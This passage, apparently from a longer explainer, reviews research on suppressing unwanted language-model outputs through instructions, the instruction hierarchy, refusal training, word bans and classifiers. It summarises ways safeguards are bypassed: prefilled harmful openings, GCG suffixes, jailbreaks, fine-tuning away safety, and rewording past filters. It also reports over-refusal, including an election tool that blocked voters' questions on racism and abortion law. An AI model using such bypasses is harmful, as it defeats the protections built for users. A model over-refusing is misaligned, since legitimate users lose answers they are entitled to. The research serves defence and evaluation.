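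These estimates depend heavily on how the software generates prompts. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to generate the prompts, the estimate for one Nvidia model fell from 55% to 0.9%. They therefore warn against reading the results as rates for real users.

The studies' probabilities are hard to compare directly because they measure different things:

| | What varies | What counts as the event |
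|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The reply to a fixed prompt | A judge finds the reply harmful, sycophantic or invented |
| Yang and colleagues | The reply to a fixed prompt | The reply has a checkable property, such as containing a token |
| Liu and colleagues | The reply to a fixed prompt | The reply's score, for toxicity for example, passes a threshold |
| Jones and colleagues | The query, and in some tests the reply | Mostly, the reply is one fixed sentence |
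| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Randomly generated input | The most probable next token is a chosen one |
| Eshra and colleagues | Randomly generated prompt | The reply is extremely long or repetitive |

### From query risk to a rate in use

A deployed chatbot's rate of bad replies depends on each context's query risk and how often that context occurs. A toxicity classifier flagged 0.09% of Grok's public replies, which directly measures such a rate but doesn't show which contexts were dangerous.

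Liu and colleagues note that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times daily. This holds if one in a million is the average over all messages. If it is instead the risk for one particular question, and one message in a million asks that question, the bad reply appears about once in 400 days. If the same number of messages used a wording with a risk of 0.19, it would appear about 475 times a day.

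Existing measurements of query risk cover only part of what a developer would need. Angell and colleagues studied small downloadable models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their method needs access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on Grok. A company could use it on its own models, but it would be less reliable for longer replies. The method gives each reply a weight, which is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the original and steered models compound over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

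Their tests also stopped after one reply. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to conversations by adding a model that plays the user. The result would then depend on how the simulated user reacts to each answer. For example, almost any chatbot would look safe if the simulated user gave up after the first refusal.

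## Lowering the probability again: instructions, training and output filters

A developer who finds that a phrase is too likely can add an instruction to the context, train the model further, or filter the text before anyone sees it. An instruction changes the output distribution only in contexts that contain it, while training changes the model. A filter can block some outputs without changing the distribution.

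### Telling a model not to say something

An instruction such as "do not mention X" might make a language model more likely to mention X, because it puts X into the context, where the model can copy it. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear sometimes find the thought harder to avoid, which psychologists call ironic rebound.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used Qwen2.5-7B to test instructions that forbid a word. Each of the 2,500 prompts called for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and then forbade the expected word. Rana measured the word's probability without the instruction and sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction included.

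| Probability of the word without the instruction | Number of prompts | Answers that used the word despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

In the bottom row, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of about 0.56, though not always by enough to prevent the word. The top row is closer to the situation of a developer worried about a rare phrase. There the instruction had almost no effect on average, because it lowered the word's probability by 0.02 in the 942 prompts where greedy decoding then avoided the word, but raised it by 0.41 in the 62 where greedy decoding produced it.

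Across all 2,500 prompts, the instruction made the model more likely to say the forbidden word in about one case in six. This rebound effect accounts for only 27% of the failures. In most of the other failures, the instruction lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

Rana found that the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain why the instruction sometimes fails. A more informative test replaced the model's late-layer activations, at the point where the answer begins, with those from a run without the instruction. This raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 where the instruction had worked, but lowered it by up to 0.15 where the instruction had failed, which suggests that in those failures the instruction had made the word more likely.

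Even the unlikely words in this experiment were good answers to their questions, because Rana kept only prompts for which another language model independently gave the same word. The results may not apply to a slur that has nothing to do with the user's question.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reported rebound in most of the nine models tested, with little or none in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers told each model not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability at the end. The word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long text. But the long prompts contained the instruction too, so this comparison mainly shows that the effect of naming a word fades with distance. It doesn't show that the word was more likely than it would have been with no instruction.

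Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts with and without an instruction not to mention a concept. Llama-3.1-8B named the concept in 10% of its replies when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt told it not to. The zero may be too low, because the researchers excluded replies that broke the instruction from some analyses and don't make clear whether this was one of them. Even if they excluded none here, zero failures in 136 prompts would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

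Replies to prompts that forbade a concept were still slightly closer to it in meaning than replies to prompts that never mentioned it. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Those replies are harmless, but they show that an instruction can remove a phrase without removing the subject.

Instructions also worked fairly well in the word game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related ones. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two models 194 Italian Taboo cards. Gemma-3-4B followed the rules on 34.0% of the cards when it wasn't told the forbidden words and on 91.2% when an instruction listed them. GPT-OSS-20B followed the rules on 72.2% when it answered immediately and on 97.4% when it could reason first.

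Much of the difference in results probably arises because Taboo players can describe a word in many ways, while Rana's prompts usually had one good answer, which the instruction forbade. An instruction is more likely to work if it leaves the model something sensible to say, so a developer might do better to describe the wanted reply than to list unwanted phrases. Rana suggests forbidding a category instead of a particular word, but did not test this. xAI's warning to Grok in July 2025 about trusting third-party sources was a broad instruction of this kind.

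Developers can also use software to write the instruction. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, used a search much like GCG to find a string of tokens that makes refusals more likely. The software picks the jailbreak that works best against the current string, then swaps tokens in the string to make the model refuse anyway, and repeats. Jailbreaks succeeded on 6% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Llama 2 when the finished string was added to the prompt. The models and attacks are now old.

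### Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's

An instruction in the system prompt is little use if a user can override it. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes how to train a model to put the developer's instructions first. In some training examples, a lower-ranked message, such as a user's request or a retrieved web page, conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In other examples the two are compatible, and the model learns to follow both.

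The training improved GPT-3.5's resistance to attempts to extract its system prompt by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training examples included no jailbreaks. But the model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Giving developers' instructions higher priority helps only when those instructions are the better ones. In July 2025, xAI itself instructed Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. A model that gave developers' instructions even higher priority might have followed that one more closely.

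### Why refusal training is often shallow

Safety training affects the start of a reply more than the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help, so safety training could achieve a lot just by making such openings likely.

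To find out whether it had done so, the researchers compared the trained and untrained models at each token of a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

D = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the trained and untrained models give to token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If there are only two possible tokens, and the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 while the untrained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.34. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in one model and 0.55 and 0.45 in the other, it is 0.005. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

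The chain rule explains why such training looks successful. The invented phrase from the first section has token probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.95 in its loaded context. If training divides the first probability by 1,000 and leaves the others alone, the whole phrase becomes 1,000 times less likely. But if a user gets the first token into the reply, the rest will still follow 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.95).

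Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods do little to teach a model more than this. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own replies, nearly all of those replies soon begin with a refusal, so the model gets almost no practice at stopping a harmful answer it has already started.

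The researchers tested this weakness by prefilling Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The model gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time when they supplied five tokens and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. To reduce the weakness, they trained the model on examples that contain a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They used 256 of these examples, along with harmless requests to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

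| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful replies before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general quality fell only slightly, with its replies beating those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The smaller improvement against GCG suggests that the opening is only part of the problem, since the search can still find suffixes that work on the retrained model.

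Shallow training is also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues trained the original chat model on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to its parameters. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens of its replies. A training method that discouraged changes to those tokens kept the share at 4.6% after the full training, compared with 88.9% without it. A company that lets customers train its models could use such a method, but it can't make people who have downloaded a model use it.

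### Later attempts to train deeper

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, showed that newer models had the same weakness. After 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the refusal rates of several models fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that abandoned the harmful answer without using one.

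They also tested Qi and colleagues' remedy on Gemma 2 9B with much longer openings. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model almost never refused. The retraining had used openings of up to 100 tokens, so its effect evidently carried over to longer ones, but not reliably.

Zhang and colleagues' own method needs no further training. At intervals, the software copies the unfinished reply and inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Safety training links refusal to that marker, so the model often refuses there even in the middle of a harmful answer. When it does, the software stops the original reply. This brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 tokens.

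In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed the order of the training examples instead. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. The training had three stages, each of which started from the previous stage's model and introduced the easier pairs first. When the researchers supplied a harmful opening, the models gave harmful answers 29%, 24% and 15% of the time, compared with 42%, 60% and 34% after standard training on the same pairs.

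Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies. This measurement is unusually relevant to exact phrases, because most safety tests record only whether a judge considers a reply harmful. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method. In natural logarithms, these reductions make a typical token about 27 times and about 8,000 times less likely, respectively. Standard training therefore had an effect beyond the opening, but not enough to stop many of the attacks. The replies were similar to those in the training data, so the reduction might be smaller for a different kind of phrase.

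As of late 2026, researchers still describe safety training as shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tries to address this by having the model assess a conversation before it answers, which moves much of the training's effect to the assessment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that protecting the first few tokens may not be enough, because a reply can also turn harmful later. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions against generalising from the models researchers have examined. Most of the detailed measurements come from small downloadable models.

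Shallow training should work best on phrases that open a reply or follow an obviously compliant opening. It protects less against a phrase whose unlikely token comes near the end, such as the name in a false accusation, because nothing in the opening calls for a refusal.

### Lists of banned words

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words or phrases. A developer can apply it to the user's request, to the finished reply, or to each token as the software chooses it. Unlike training, the last method can make a banned token's probability exactly zero, by setting its score to minus infinity.

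Candussio and colleagues tried this in their Taboo experiment. Before each description, their software banned every token that could begin a forbidden word or a related word. Gemma then followed the rules on 98.5% of the cards, up from 91.2% with the instruction. Because tokens are often pieces of words, such a ban also affects words that aren't forbidden. For example, the software might ban "car" to block "carpet", which could make it harder for the model to write "cartoon" and "careful".

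A second version of the filter checked each word only after the model had finished it. If the word was forbidden, the filter went back to the start of the word and made the model choose a different token. This avoided most of the accidental bans, and Gemma followed the rules on 96.4% of the cards.

When GPT-OSS-20B could reason first, both filters did worse than the instruction, at 92.3% and 87.1% compared with 97.4%. With the filters, the model more often used the word it was supposed to be describing, which was against the rules but not on the list of blocked words. Blocking some words makes all the others more likely, including other unwanted ones.

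A list also matches only specific wording. In the first section's invented example, where 500 other replies express the same idea, a perfect ban on the target phrase would still let through about 93% of the objectionable replies. People can usually get past a list by rewording their request.

### What a blocked word costs

Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, two AI tools, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, offered voters neutral information about the parties' positions. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) found in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* that WAHLWEISE refused questions containing certain terms. Wahl.Chat seemed to filter its answers instead, which made its filter harder to test.

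The researchers took 54 sensitive terms from the website of Germany's domestic intelligence agency and asked WAHLWEISE for each party's position on them. It blocked 43 of the questions, returned a message that it lacked context for nine, and answered two. The blocked terms included *Nationalsozialismus* (National Socialism), *Faschismus* (fascism) and *Rassismus* (racism), so a voter who asked what the parties proposed to do about racism would have got no answer.

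Some of the filter's choices were hard to justify. WAHLWEISE answered the question about right-wing extremism but blocked those about left-wing extremism, socialism and communism. The researchers had picked terms they expected to cause trouble, so 43 out of 54 is a poor guide to how often the filter blocked ordinary voters' questions. But it also rejected a question about abortion law, one of 38 that a government agency had selected to help voters compare the parties.

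The list also failed to prevent embarrassing answers, which was presumably its purpose. When the researchers rephrased their questions, all of the blocked terms got through, and some answers falsely linked a mainstream party to extremist groups. WAHLWEISE therefore withheld information from people who asked directly and gave false information to some people who asked indirectly.

Many people have good reasons to use offensive phrases. A historian may need to quote Nazi propaganda, a teacher may want to explain why a slogan is antisemitic, and a content moderator may need to know what a coded insult means. A filter that only checks for listed words can't tell their requests from a troll's.

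### Classifiers that read the whole reply

A classifier scores each reply, like the judges that researchers use, and the software blocks any reply that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Because the classifier can often read the request as well, it can in principle allow a phrase in a history lesson and block it in a threat. Lowering the threshold catches more bad replies but also blocks more good ones.

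Zhang and colleagues compared several classifiers on conversations that contained the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 91% to 95% of them, depending on the set of requests, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 96% to nearly 100%. Llama Guard also flagged some harmless conversations: 13.2% of those based on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, 6.7% of those based on simple programming problems, and 0.2% of those based on primary-school mathematics. The share of replies wrongly blocked therefore depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for.

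Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters designed to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The company wrote rules about what was allowed, used language models to produce training examples from those rules, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check replies. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

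*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a small classifier checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads each reply together with what came before it. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to run a large classifier on every conversation, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Its filters, too, are for dangerous technical information. Whether a phrase is offensive often depends more on who is speaking and why, so a classifier for slurs or false accusations might make more mistakes.

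Zhang and colleagues built a filter that needs even less computation, only one extra pass through the network. It applies a simple linear formula to the model's activations at the inserted assistant marker, which distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. Using the filter to stop replies blocked nearly all harmful continuations, even after 2,500 tokens, with few mistakes on harmless tasks.

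Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that checks only the finished reply may act after the user has read or screenshotted the offensive part. Checking at intervals reduces this problem, but the classifier then has to judge incomplete text. A sentence that quotes a slogan may look like an endorsement until the next sentence condemns it. For a public account like Grok's, the developer can hold each post until the check is complete.

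If objectionable replies are rare, most of the replies that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose ten replies in a million are objectionable, and the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks one harmless reply in 1,000. It will block nine or ten objectionable replies and about 1,000 harmless ones. A developer might accept that for a chatbot that posts in public, where one bad reply can reach millions of people and blocking a harmless one does little harm. The same threshold would be much harder to defend in a private conversation with a historian.
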